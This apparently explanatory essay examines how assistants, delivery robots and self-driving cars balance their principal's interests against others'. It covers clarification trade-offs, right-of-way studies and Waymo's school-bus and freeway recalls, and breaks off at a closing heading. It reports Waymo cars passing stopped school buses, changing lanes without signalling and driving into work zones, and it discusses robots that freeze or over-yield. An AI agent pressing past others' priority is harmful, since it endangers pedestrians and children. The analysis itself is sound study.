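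Sometimes it is better to act and let the other person correct any mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that compares asking now with acting and being corrected later. When users could easily correct it, the assistant often calculated that asking would add nothing. In household planning tasks where it did need to ask, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask for clarification, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

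K is lower when mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose a scheduling agent faces the same figures, but in minutes. Its user loses 8 by giving up the Tuesday slot, and the other person loses 5 by taking it. If the other person declines the invitation, the two lose 10 in total. The agent can send the Tuesday invitation if it is more than 40% sure of a yes, whereas the robot needed to be 98.5% sure. Asking first, which takes one minute, is the best choice only when the chance of a yes is between a third and a half. Above a half, the agent may as well send the invitation without asking.

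This works less well with third parties than with users. A user wants the task done properly and so has good reason to speak up. A junior colleague who gets an invitation for Tuesday at ten may accept it and quietly rearrange the morning, and the agent will record a success. An act should therefore count as reversible only if the third party can undo it easily and knows that they're welcome to. The agent can tell them so with little effort by writing "Tentative, please move it if this is awkward" in the invitation.

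A model that reasons more won't necessarily make these choices well without help from developers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

When a choice is within the agent's authority, the agent can weigh the benefit of asking the principal against the delay and interruption. It has to ask about choices outside its authority, even if it is nearly sure of the answer. For example, if the only way to get a Tuesday slot is to cancel the user's appointment with a client, the user has to make that decision. The principal's consent also has limits. A customer can tell a delivery robot to hurry and accept the risk of spilled soup, but can't accept the risk of injury on a pedestrian's behalf.

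### Writing the weight as an angle

Psychologists describe the same trade-off with an angle called social value orientation, which captures how someone weighs their own reward against another person's. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, who use it to predict how other drivers will behave, write it as

utility = cos φ · own reward + sin φ · other's reward

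At 0° (egoistic), only one's own reward counts. At 45° (prosocial), the two rewards count equally, and at 90° (altruistic), only the other person's counts. At −45° (competitive), the person gains from the other's loss. For an agent, "own reward" means its principal's reward.

For angles between −90° and 90°, dividing the formula by cos φ changes no choices and gives own reward + tan φ · other's reward, so λ equals tan φ. *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour* (Panizza, Vostroknutov and Coricelli, 2021) uses this version and gives the example of 30°, where one point for the other person is worth about 0.58 of a point for oneself. A λ of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of about 27°.

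The angle strongly affects what the robot does at the door. At 30°, K falls to about 158 because the robot gives less weight to the pedestrian's bruises. The expected loss from pressing at q = 0.98 is then about 6, so the robot presses, whereas a robot at 45° would wait. At 58° or more, the robot waits even if the pedestrian is certain to step aside.

Measuring how people divide money gives limited help in picking the angle. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) reports a study in which 56 students divided money between themselves and a stranger. About 59% came out as prosocial and 35% as individualistic, the paper's term for egoistic. Scores on this scale don't convert directly into λ. A perfect altruist has an infinite λ but scores 61.39° because of the choices on offer, and the tangent of that angle is about 1.83. The scores also predict behaviour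 only weakly. In a second group of 100 people, the correlation between the angle and cooperation in a one-off game was 0.24. How someone divides money with a stranger also doesn't determine how they would want an agent to treat strangers on their behalf.

Writing an angle of 30° into a model's instructions will probably move it in the right direction, but it won't reliably produce a λ of 0.58. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in a game where two players take turns either grabbing the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passing. Models told to act more prosocially were generally slower to grab. But in the version where the pot vanishes if nobody takes it, a coin flip came closer to human play than six of the eight models did. The models' own measured orientation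 also shifted with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

Another limit of the angle, which it shares with any fixed weight, is that at 45° every split of a fixed sum of money scores the same, however lopsided.

### Where the rule can mislead

The rule assumes that one person's seconds are comparable with another's. Soni and Fox also count in seconds, so they don't have to convert delays and collisions into another unit. But five seconds matter more to someone running for a train than to someone out for a stroll, and the robot can't tell which is which. It also knows its customer's deadline but has to guess the stranger's, so it will tend to underrate the stranger's loss. A small error can change the answer. If the pedestrian really loses 7 seconds instead of 5, the loss from pressing at q = 0.99 is 8.93 seconds, and the robot should have waited. Converting everything to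 money would probably be worse, since a well-paid customer's seconds would then count for more than nearly everybody else's.

A more serious problem is that q depends on how the agent has behaved before. If a fleet always waits, q will fall as people learn to walk in front of it. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, in which people tended to act more selfishly toward those players and tried to exploit them. This tendency may vary by country. According to *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans in two simple money games, while people in Japan treated them alike. Neither game was Chicken, so the results give no value for q at a door, but they suggest that a q measured in one country may not apply in another.

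The reverse problem can arise in any fleet that learns from its own records. A robot that never stops teaches people to get out of its way, which raises q, the estimated chance that they will give way. The rule then recommends pressing because people have learned to fear the robot. A developer can avoid this loop by estimating q from how pedestrians treat an unfamiliar robot or a person with a trolley, and by deciding who has priority before doing the calculation.

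Across a fleet, small risks add up just as small delays do. In a million encounters like the one at the door, all at q = 0.99, where the robot should press, the time customers save outweighs the time pedestrians spend waiting, but there are also 10,000 collisions. If that number is shocking, 200 was too low a value for K, and a fleet operator should do this multiplication before choosing one. The total also doesn't show how unevenly the waiting is distributed. A resident whose front door is on the delivery route may step aside twenty times a day, while most of the city never does. If three people are queuing behind the pedestrian, d_t is 20 and the robot should wait.

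Priority fits the formula least well. A developer could try to include it by counting any delay to someone who arrived first as, say, ten seconds longer than it is, but the robot would then go ahead of that person whenever its customer's lunch was late enough. A person with priority is entitled to decide whether to give it up. The robot can ask them to, but it can't make that decision for them by calculating that its customer is in more of a hurry. Emergencies are an exception, though custom and law mostly deal with those by giving ambulances a priority of their own.

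This is why priority is the second step, and the formula is for cases where nobody has a clear claim, such as two parties reaching the door together. When the principal has priority, the pedestrian is only waiting as custom requires, so the agent can reasonably leave out λ·q·d_t, but it must still count the expected loss from a clash. At 98%, that loss is 4, which is less than 8, so the robot would go. At 95%, the loss is 10, so the robot should let the pedestrian through even though it was there first.

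## Right of way for robots among pedestrians

In the late 1990s, museums in Germany and the United States used robots to guide visitors. For years afterwards, most designers treated people as moving obstacles. A robot designed this way can't benefit from having right of way, because its planning software never accounts for people letting it through, so it stops in a dense crowd.

### Why cautious robots freeze

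Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Soni and Fox use the name for a robot that people have learned to push past, but the original problem arises even when nobody is taking advantage of the robot.

The planner predicts where each person will be over the next few seconds. These predictions become less certain the further ahead they go, so the area each person might occupy grows. With enough people, these areas cover the whole width of the room. Every path forward then crosses a spot where somebody might be, so the planner either halts the robot or sends it on a long detour.

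Better prediction alone doesn't solve this problem, though several research groups tried it. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains why. If three people are walking abreast toward the robot, even a planner that predicts each of their steps exactly will find no gap between them. They would probably open one, as they would for another person, but the planner treats their paths as already fixed.

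Trautman's solution is to predict everyone's path jointly, including the robot's. The model scores each combination of paths by how likely each path is on its own, given how that person has been walking. It then multiplies the score, for every pair and every moment, by

1 − α·exp(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they need, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. When α is 1, the factor is zero if the two are in the same spot and approaches 1 as they move apart.

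Suppose the robot and a pedestrian will pass 0.3 metres apart if the pedestrian walks straight on, and 0.8 metres apart if the pedestrian moves over. With α at 1 and 2h² at 0.5 metres, the factor is 0.45 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. Multiplied over ten moments, these become about 0.00035 and 0.105, a ratio of 300. The model therefore predicts that the pedestrian will make room, unless moving over was 300 times less likely than walking straight on to begin with. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most likely combination of paths, then measures everyone's position again and recalculates.

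This removes the freeze by counting on other people's cooperation. The formula is symmetrical, so who moves depends on whose path is easier to change, and it doesn't account for whether that person should have to move. The model provides an estimate of q in the pressing rule, the chance that the other side gives way, but it doesn't provide priority or λ.

### The cafeteria trials

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to travel 6 metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. It wore a sun hat and had a tablet for a face, because diners had barely noticed a slimmer version. An operator walked nearby and stopped it if it came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other. The researchers counted those runs as unsafe. They completed 488 runs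 over about three months, including these:

| What the planner assumed | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, at equal crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| People won't adapt to the robot | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| People and robot adapt to each other | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| The same, plus where diners tend to go | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The last column corrects for crowd density, because the planner that ignored cooperation happened to face denser crowds, which made it look worse. Weighting the other planners' results to match its mix of crowds cuts the best planner's advantage from a factor of 3.3 to about 2. That is still a large difference, though some of the densest conditions had only two or three runs.

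The planner that assumed pedestrians would not cooperate was the most dangerous. It tended to creep along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting things. A simpler planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed for anyone in the way, was never unsafe but stopped making progress once crowd density passed 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8, where people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, every planner failed consistently. People steering the robot by remote control never needed the emergency stop, though they also found such crowds extremely difficult.

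The operator's presence probably changed how diners behaved, as Trautman and colleagues acknowledge. *Frozone* (2020) later reduced freezing by steering a robot away from areas where it is likely to get stuck, but it could not prevent freezing altogether without human cooperation. So a robot that works in crowds sometimes needs people to let it through, and its designer has to decide when it may expect them to.

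### When to claim a turn

The simplest custom is that whoever reaches a doorway first goes first. Thomas (2019), in *Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments*, reports two studies of whether people extend this custom to robots. In each, 20 participants carried paperwork through a doorway while a robot came the other way, and then came back. Either the person or the robot always started 2 metres from the door and the other 4 metres, so it was fairly clear who should go first.

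When the first robot met someone, it backed up half a step and waited before trying again, for two seconds if it was the robot's turn and eight if it was the person's. People nearly always went first when it was their turn, but when it was the robot's turn and they were free to choose, they gave way only 50.8% of the time.

Participants had asked for clearer signals, so the second robot worked out earlier whose turn it was. If the person was closer, it pulled over well before the door. If the robot was closer, it sped up from 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second. It also changed the colour of its lights and chirped. People now gave way on the robot's turn 65.4% of the time.

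*Right of Way, Assertiveness and Social Recognition in Human-Robot Doorway Interaction* (Vaughan and Thomas, 2019) concludes that the new behaviour made people more likely to respect the robot's turn, but the evidence is weak. Thomas calculates that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The calculation also treats each person's three encounters as if they involved three different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

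There is better evidence that taking turns saves time overall. In the second study, the person and the robot took an average of 12.8 seconds to both reach their destinations when the person respected the robot's turn, and 18.7 seconds when the person didn't. But a person who goes out of turn may well arrive sooner, while the robot's customer waits longer.

With the more assertive robot, errors spoiled 11 encounters, up from 5, mostly when both sides tried to go at once. Three participants thought a robot should never have right of way, compared with one before. Some of the harshest comments came from people who gave way but felt the robot had forced them to, which Thomas calls "agency alienation". Those encounters would count as successes if measured only by who went first.

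An operator could reasonably let a robot go first when it clearly arrives first, as it did in these studies, and have it yield when it and a pedestrian arrive almost together. Disagreement about who was first is most likely in these close cases, and a person who thinks they were first will see an accelerating robot as cutting in.

### Whose errand counts as urgent

Arrival order doesn't settle who goes first when two parties are already waiting for the same thing, and a robot's operator may think a hot meal should go first anyway. In an online study, *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) asked 335 people to imagine coming home with heavy shopping, under time pressure, to an elevator with room for either them or a delivery robot.

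Some participants had read that the robot would give priority to humans, and others that it was programmed to behave "in a dominant manner". In the videos, the robot either asked ("Would you please let me go first?") or ordered ("Let me go first!"), and in both cases explained that the food was getting cold. Participants who let it go first had to wait 30 seconds. The table shows how many yielded.

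| What participants had read, and what the robot did | Polite request | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to humans; waited | 68% | 50% |
| Gives priority to humans; went first anyway | 62% | 56% |
| Dominant; went first | 83% | 65% |

When the robot said nothing, between 34% and 48% of people let it go first, so asking helped. Asking politely didn't get significantly more people to step aside than ordering them to, but participants found the polite robot more acceptable and trusted it more. The 83% figure warrants some caution because it was not significantly higher than the 68% for a polite robot that people expected to wait.

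Babel and colleagues suggest that the public may need to see service robots more as equals, since they now do jobs that people used to do. Participants said they would defer more to a human courier than to the robot in some of the same situations. In one, for example, 86% would defer to the courier and 68% to the robot. However, participants had only imagined the courier, while they had watched a video of the robot.

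A less comfortable explanation for the 83% is that people who have read that a machine is dominant may step aside because they see no point in resisting. That raises q without giving the robot a better claim to the elevator. Participants who wanted to go first but watched the polite robot go in, after reading that it would wait, scored 5.6 on a measure of anger and resistance, compared with 2.4 for those who had agreed to wait.

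Urgency is also easy to overclaim. Bystanders can't check whether the food is really getting cold, and the operator gains whenever they believe it. If robots claim urgency for every lunch delivery, people will stop believing them, even when a hospital robot is carrying medication. A sensible test is whether the bystander would agree to wait if they knew what the robot was carrying. Most people would for medication. A robot delivering lunch can ask to go first and take the next elevator if the answer is no.

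Making robots too deferential or too assertive can hurt someone. Babel and colleagues worry that treating robots as inferior could escalate into bullying, such as people knocking over delivery robots. They also worry about an assertive robot taking the elevator from an older person or someone who can't stand for long. The second problem seems more serious, because when a delivery robot is knocked over, its owner loses money and a customer misses a meal, while the person left waiting for the elevator may be in pain.

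### How to show what the robot will do

A robot that yields to a pedestrian also has to make that obvious. In *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction*, 102 people watched videos of a robot giving way at a doorway and rated backing away as the most socially acceptable signal. This makes sense because backing away also opens up the space, while a robot that merely stops could be yielding, waiting for an answer or broken.

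Trautman and colleagues noticed the same ambiguity in the cafeteria. When someone blocked their cooperative robot, it kept turning on the spot, which showed that it was searching for a way through. One diner worked this out and kept stepping in front of it, which led to what the researchers called a "robot dance".

Signals do harm when they don't match the movement that follows. *Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation* (Xiao, Mead and Mirsky, 2023) reports an experiment, using people instead of robots, in which researchers walked toward pedestrians in a US campus hallway and dodged to one side about a metre away. When the researchers looked in the direction they were moving, 25% of encounters ended in a bump, a brush or an abrupt swerve, compared with 48% when they looked the other way. A robot whose lights or "eyes" point left while its wheels turn right would probably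 cause similar confusion.

Speech has a different weakness because a request to pass may not show people which way the robot will go. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) describes a busy part of central Seoul where commuters hurried along on their phones, looking straight ahead. The robots were about knee-high, so people often saw them only at the last moment. The robots' recorded request to pass had this problem, as did the car horn they also used.

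*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) finds that the benefit of readable movement depends on how a robot displays its intentions and on whether the person is distracted. Safety therefore shouldn't depend on a pedestrian noticing a signal such as a green light. Slowing down protects even someone who is reading a text message.

Speeding up is the riskiest way for a robot to signal that it is taking its turn. It can clear a doorway sooner, as in Thomas's second study, but it leaves the robot less time to stop if the person hasn't understood. The *Protocol* sets an ideal in which people would barely notice the robot. A robot that chirps and accelerates toward a door falls short of that ideal, even when it is the robot's turn to go.

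### When to back off

Sometimes a person won't or can't move. Thomas's first robot stopped if anyone came within 0.35 metres while it was advancing, waited for them to clear the way, and retreated if they didn't. The more assertive setting made it wait longer before retreating. The system treated anyone who still stood in the doorway after that as an obstacle, which it left to other software. This is a significant gap on a street, where the person may have a walking frame and need another minute.

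Yielding also involves moving to a place where people can get by. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) studied how robots should behave during building evacuations. People felt calmer when a robot pulled into a niche in the wall and let them pass. They seemed disappointed when a robot drove past an available niche, even though it hadn't obstructed anyone.

Robots that froze or took the shortest route didn't disappoint people in the same way, perhaps because people expected little of them. If so, a robot that moves skilfully will also have to be more considerate, since people will assume it could have made room.

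Stopping is therefore a poor default in narrow places. A robot that halts in a doorway gives up its turn but still blocks everyone else. It should stop before the door or pull to one side, and an operator can check for failures by measuring how long its robots stand in doorways and on ramps. A robot can also give people too much room. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* reviews earlier hallway experiments, which found that passing too close invaded people's personal space, while very wide detours looked inefficient.

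### Delivery robots on the pavement

Laboratory participants know that someone is studying them, and people watching a video face no risk of being run over. Observations on real streets avoid both problems, but so far they are few and mostly small.

In *Navigating Shared Space*, Marohn (2025) watched 25 pedestrians meet delivery robots in West Hollywood, California. Eleven veered, five slowed or stopped, and nine carried on as before. People reacted more strongly when the robot approached head-on, and in crowded stretches they often veered into the street to get past the robot and each other. With only 25 encounters, these proportions are very rough. The study also didn't compare how people walk around a person pushing a trolley, so it can't show how much of the veering was due to the robot being a robot, though stepping into traffic is a serious danger either way.

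People in the two Seoul districts were still making way for the robots after more than a year, but didn't show them much respect. Cheon and Shin saw people fiddling with the antennas, and some opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants. So people can routinely give way to a robot without thinking it deserves the right of way.

Other pavement robots seem to do much more of the waiting. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) cites a 2019 study in which they spend 30% of their travel time waiting for pedestrians. An operator can't tell from the waiting time alone whether such a robot is yielding properly on a busy street or yielding far too much.

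A fleet can also block a pavement without any single robot behaving badly, because requiring each robot to stop for people does not prevent several from stopping in the same place. When Coco's robots clustered in Chicago in 2026, CBS News's *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) reported residents' frustration about traffic jams where pedestrians need free access. The company apologised and said that being a good neighbour mattered to it.

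Wheelchair users have the most to lose when a robot is in the way. Most pedestrians can squeeze past it or step off the kerb, but a wheelchair user may need the full width of the pavement. If a robot stops at the top of a kerb ramp to give way, someone crossing the road in a wheelchair may be stuck in traffic until it moves. In the pressing rule, that person's loss is closer to K, the loss from a clash, than to the loss from a five-second delay. Cheon and Shin mention an earlier pilot on city pavements that revealed obstruction and accessibility problems.

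Governments have so far mostly decided whether robots may use the pavement at all. Xiao and colleagues cite press reports that Toronto's council voted to ban them in 2021 and that Kirkland, near Seattle, turned down small Amazon robots for the time being in 2022. South Korea, by contrast, gave delivery robots a two-year exemption from road traffic regulations. More recently, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026), cities have been exploring whether the robots' data and revenue could help make pavements more accessible.

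Wider pavements would reduce the number of encounters in which somebody has to give way, but neither a ban nor an exemption determines who goes first in those that remain. A city that allows robots could settle the worst cases with a few rules, such as requiring robots to wait clear of kerb ramps and to back out of any passage too narrow for a wheelchair to pass them. An inspector could check compliance with both rules using a tape measure and video.

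### Customs differ from place to place

The right level of assertiveness also depends on local habits. Xiao and colleagues compared 145 encounters in the American hallway with 100 on a pavement at an Israeli university. The walker and the pedestrian gently bumped into each other about 38 times in Israel and about 3 times in the United States. Americans had fewer conflicts when the walker dodged to the right, but in Israel the side it chose made no significant difference.

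A robot that keeps right and leaves a wide margin might therefore work well on the American campus but get stuck on the Israeli one, while a robot tuned to the Israeli campus could seem aggressive in the United States. The difference between the campuses may not reflect a difference between the countries, since one site was a hallway and the other a pavement, and different people did the walking. Pedestrians may also treat robots differently from strangers. Their reactions can vary even within one city. In Seoul, commuters in the central district rushed past the robots, while people in the quieter district often stopped to watch them.

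An operator moving into a new area should therefore watch how people there pass each other before setting how much room the robot leaves and which side it keeps to. Local custom can reasonably decide those things, but it shouldn't decide how hard a robot may bump into people, because pedestrians who don't mind brushing shoulders with a stranger haven't agreed to be hit by a robot making a delivery for someone else.

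## Merging and crossing by self-driving cars

Unlike pavements, which mostly have customs, roads have written rules about who goes first, but these don't cover every situation. A car joining a full lane has to give way to the drivers already in it. If it waited for them to make room unprompted, it could be stuck at the end of the slip road until rush hour ended. Human drivers indicate, edge over and watch how the car behind responds, and engineers have been teaching self-driving cars to do the same for about a decade.

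### How a car claims a gap

Earlier planners predicted where other vehicles would go and stayed out of their way, so in heavy traffic they had much the same trouble as robots that freeze in crowds. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, instead treated the other driver's next move as a response to the car's own. For any movement *a* that the car might make, their planner predicts the driver's best response, h(a), and it picks the movement with the best overall outcome:

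choose *a* to maximise R_car(a, h(a)), where h(a) is the *h* that maximises R_driver(a, h)

R_car and R_driver score outcomes for the car and the driver, based on factors such as progress, lane keeping and the danger of a collision. The researchers obtained R_driver through inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the preferences that would best explain recorded driving. The car plans a few steps ahead, takes the first one, observes what the driver did and recalculates.

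The car's calculation produced signals that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, and it blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third. At a junction it backed up slightly, which got the other driver to go first. Ten people then drove alongside it in a simulator, and it changed their driving in the intended direction.

Suppose a car on the slip road would lose 15 seconds by waiting for the next gap, and the driver behind the current gap would lose 2 seconds by easing off. A selfish driver will close the gap if the car only indicates, but will brake if the car puts its nose across the line, because closing the gap would then cause a collision. A planner that counts only its own progress will therefore nose in.

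That seems fair here, since one person loses 2 seconds and another saves 15. But the planner gives the other driver's lost time no weight. It would also nose in to save 1 second even if that delayed the driver behind by 10, because that driver would still rather brake than crash.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, added the missing weight by penalizing the car for making the other driver worse off than that driver would otherwise have been, for example if the car had not been there. The penalty also helped them explain recordings of human drivers, which suggests that drivers give some weight to each other's time.

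A considerate car can still signal for a gap by indicating and drifting toward the line while staying in its own lane, which leaves the driver behind free to refuse. If the driver slows, the car merges; otherwise it drops back and tries the next gap. In a companion paper, Sadigh's group had a car nudge toward another lane to find out whether the driver there was paying attention.

The car has to ask to merge while it can still stop gently if the other driver refuses. At 30 km/h it needs about 17 metres to stop gently, and it covers another 8 while it waits a second for the answer. With less than about 26 metres of slip road left, it is too late to ask, because a refusal would force the car to brake hard or barge in.

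A planner that looks only a moment ahead may miss this, but planning further ahead takes a lot of computation when each driver's choice depends on the other's. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) splits the problem in two. A simplified game covers the next stretch of road, and its result guides a detailed plan for the next moments.

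### Estimating how generous a driver is

In the slip-road example, information about the driver behind could help the car merge. Easing off delays that driver by 2 seconds and saves the car 15, so any driver who gives the car's time more than 2/15 of the weight they give their own will ease off as soon as the car indicates. Expressed as an angle, called social value orientation, that threshold is only about 8°.

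Schwarting and colleagues estimated another driver's angle by finding the one that best explained how the car was moving, and updated the estimate as the encounter went on. They then modelled the merge as a game in which each driver makes the best choice according to their own angle, given what the others do. On recorded motorway traffic in the United States, including the angle cut the error in predicting drivers' paths by 25%.

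Later work changed what the idea covers. *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) separates a driver's generosity from their personal goals. This helps because a driver who won't slow down may be selfish, or may just dislike braking. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) gives the example of two drivers with identical personal goals. The egoistic one holds speed and ignores the merging car, while the prosocial one slows or changes lanes. *RACE-SM* (2024) puts the angle into the merging car's own reward during training, so a developer can use it to choose how considerate the car will be.

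Using these estimates to choose whom to merge in front of seems unfair, because the car would repeatedly cut in front of generous drivers while selfish drivers kept their place. If a large fleet did this, courteous drivers would regularly be delayed. Where two queues merge, the custom of taking one car from each lane in turn avoids this, since every driver lets in one car whatever their temperament. A car can follow that custom when choosing a gap, and use its estimate to judge whether the driver behind has understood whose turn it is.

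### Cars that always stop

The opposite worry is that people will take advantage of cars that always yield. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, modelled a crossing as a game of Chicken and concluded that pedestrians could step out with impunity in front of cars built to avoid every risk.

Suppose stepping out in front of a car saves a pedestrian 20 seconds, and being hit would be as bad as losing a million seconds. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 50,000. Few people would trust an unknown human driver to stop that reliably, but they might trust a self-driving car to.

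Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) reached a similar result in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, which introduced the Sequential Chicken model. They solved the game backwards, starting from the last moment when either side could still slow down and using the value of that position to find the best choice a moment earlier.

Millard-Ball thought this would slow the cars in town, which might put people off buying them, but might also make neighbourhoods better places to walk. Some of what looks like exploitation is pedestrians using a right the law already gives them. At a marked crossing the pedestrian usually has priority, though human drivers often ignore it. A car that stops there every time gives up nothing its passenger was entitled to. Over-yielding begins where the pedestrian has no such right, for instance when someone walks out in the middle of a block because the sensor dome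 on the approaching car's roof shows that it is self-driving.

Observation supports the prediction more clearly for drivers than for pedestrians. For years, the robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, were famously polite. In WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, an interview broadcast by NPR, the reporter Katherine Bindley said that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo always let the other driver go first, and people knew it would.

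The best experiment on pedestrians is still the one by Soni and Fox, but it used a slow, supervised vehicle, so it is weak evidence of how people behave on a street. Pedestrians have a growing incentive to step out in front of self-driving cars, because doing so becomes safer as the cars' safety record improves. Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians through June 2026, where it would expect human drivers to have had 93.

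### Waymo's more assertive cars

By late 2025 Waymo had changed how its cars drove. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, as saying the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said Waymo needed this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

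Under the old setting, one regular customer avoided taking a Waymo downtown after sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture. After the change, she found the cars at least as nimble as an Uber driver, though some passes made her think "Ooh that was really close."

Bindley collected reports of the new behaviour from riders, pedestrians and the police. They look quite different once sorted by who had priority.

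| What a Waymo did | Who had priority | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Went first at a four-way stop after arriving first | The Waymo | Corrects over-yielding |
| Crossed a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck | Oncoming traffic | Reasonable if the other lane is clear |
| Accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had passed its front | The pedestrian, until clear | Alarming, even if lawful |
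| Set off beside another car at a four-way stop to avoid waiting its turn | The drivers already waiting | Over-pressing |
| Changed lanes without signalling | Drivers in that lane | Over-pressing, with no chance to object |
| Made a U-turn under a no-U-turn sign | Anyone relying on the sign | Broken rule |

Ludwick gave the delivery truck as an example of conflicting rules, since a driver shouldn't cross the line but shouldn't block traffic either. That conflict is a good reason to cross the line, but it doesn't excuse the lane change without a signal, because signalling would have delayed nobody. Ludwick declined to discuss particular incidents and said the cars are designed to respect the rules of the road.

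These are anecdotes, and people notice rude driving more readily in a self-driving car than in a taxi. Still, they suggest that Waymo's change made its cars more assertive even when others had the right of way. A developer who only wants a car to stop giving up its turn can make it more assertive when it has the right of way without changing how it behaves when someone else does.

In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, watched a Waymo make a U-turn and pulled it over. A remote operator apologised through a speaker. The officers couldn't write a ticket because California law then had no way to cite a car without a driver. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, police can now cite the company that owns the car, and companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. These rules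 give other road users at least an indirect way to get a complaint acted on.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. The US car-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo passed a bus with its stop arm out. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had probably been other cases.

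The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, including one in which a car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing. The district asked Waymo to stop operating at certain times, and Topka, who directed NHTSA's defects office, asked whether the company had done so. Waymo agreed in December to a recall, which for a robotaxi means a software update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company would not suspend service because it believed recent fixes were sufficient.

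In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to the interaction between a software update and an existing feature, rather than to the cars' new assertiveness. The feature was meant to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The update, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

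In other words, the car passed the bus while trying to yield to it. This explanation leaves out the change in driving style, though the company had worried about obstruction in both cases. The fix was to stop the software from ranking "don't be in the way" above "stay still for a stopped school bus". In the procedure for a single encounter, this fix moves the bus's claim back to the second step, before any comparison of who is delaying whom.

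The fix did not end the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes an encounter in Austin on 12 January 2026 in which an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Three cars passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the worker answered "No", and the Waymo drove on, followed by another car.

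Asking was sensible, and until the car got the answer it was more careful than the human drivers around it. But the answer was wrong, and acting on it could have hurt a child. The software should have required much more than one reply before disregarding flashing lights and an extended stop arm, since waiting would have delayed the car by perhaps a minute.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The August software release therefore can't explain all the violations, unless the fix failed to undo it.

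In June 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car could fail to recognise the zone, or could wrongly prioritise avoiding another hazard over staying out. The second problem resembles the school-bus fault, since in both the car weighed an option it should have ruled out.

In November, California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway driving nationwide. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes one of the incidents behind the ban, in which a highway patrol car was weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back and a Waymo tried to drive past it. Hogan points out that any human driver would have stayed behind the patrol car, even without knowing the manoeuvre's name. A further recall covered closed freeway lanes and junctions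 where a person directs traffic by hand.

In these failures, the software could not reliably tell who had priority. Making the cars less assertive would be a poor remedy, because a cautious car that doesn't recognise a roadblock will still drive through it when the road looks clear. An agent that can't judge priority can be too assertive in one situation and too cautious in the next.

### What the injury totals can show

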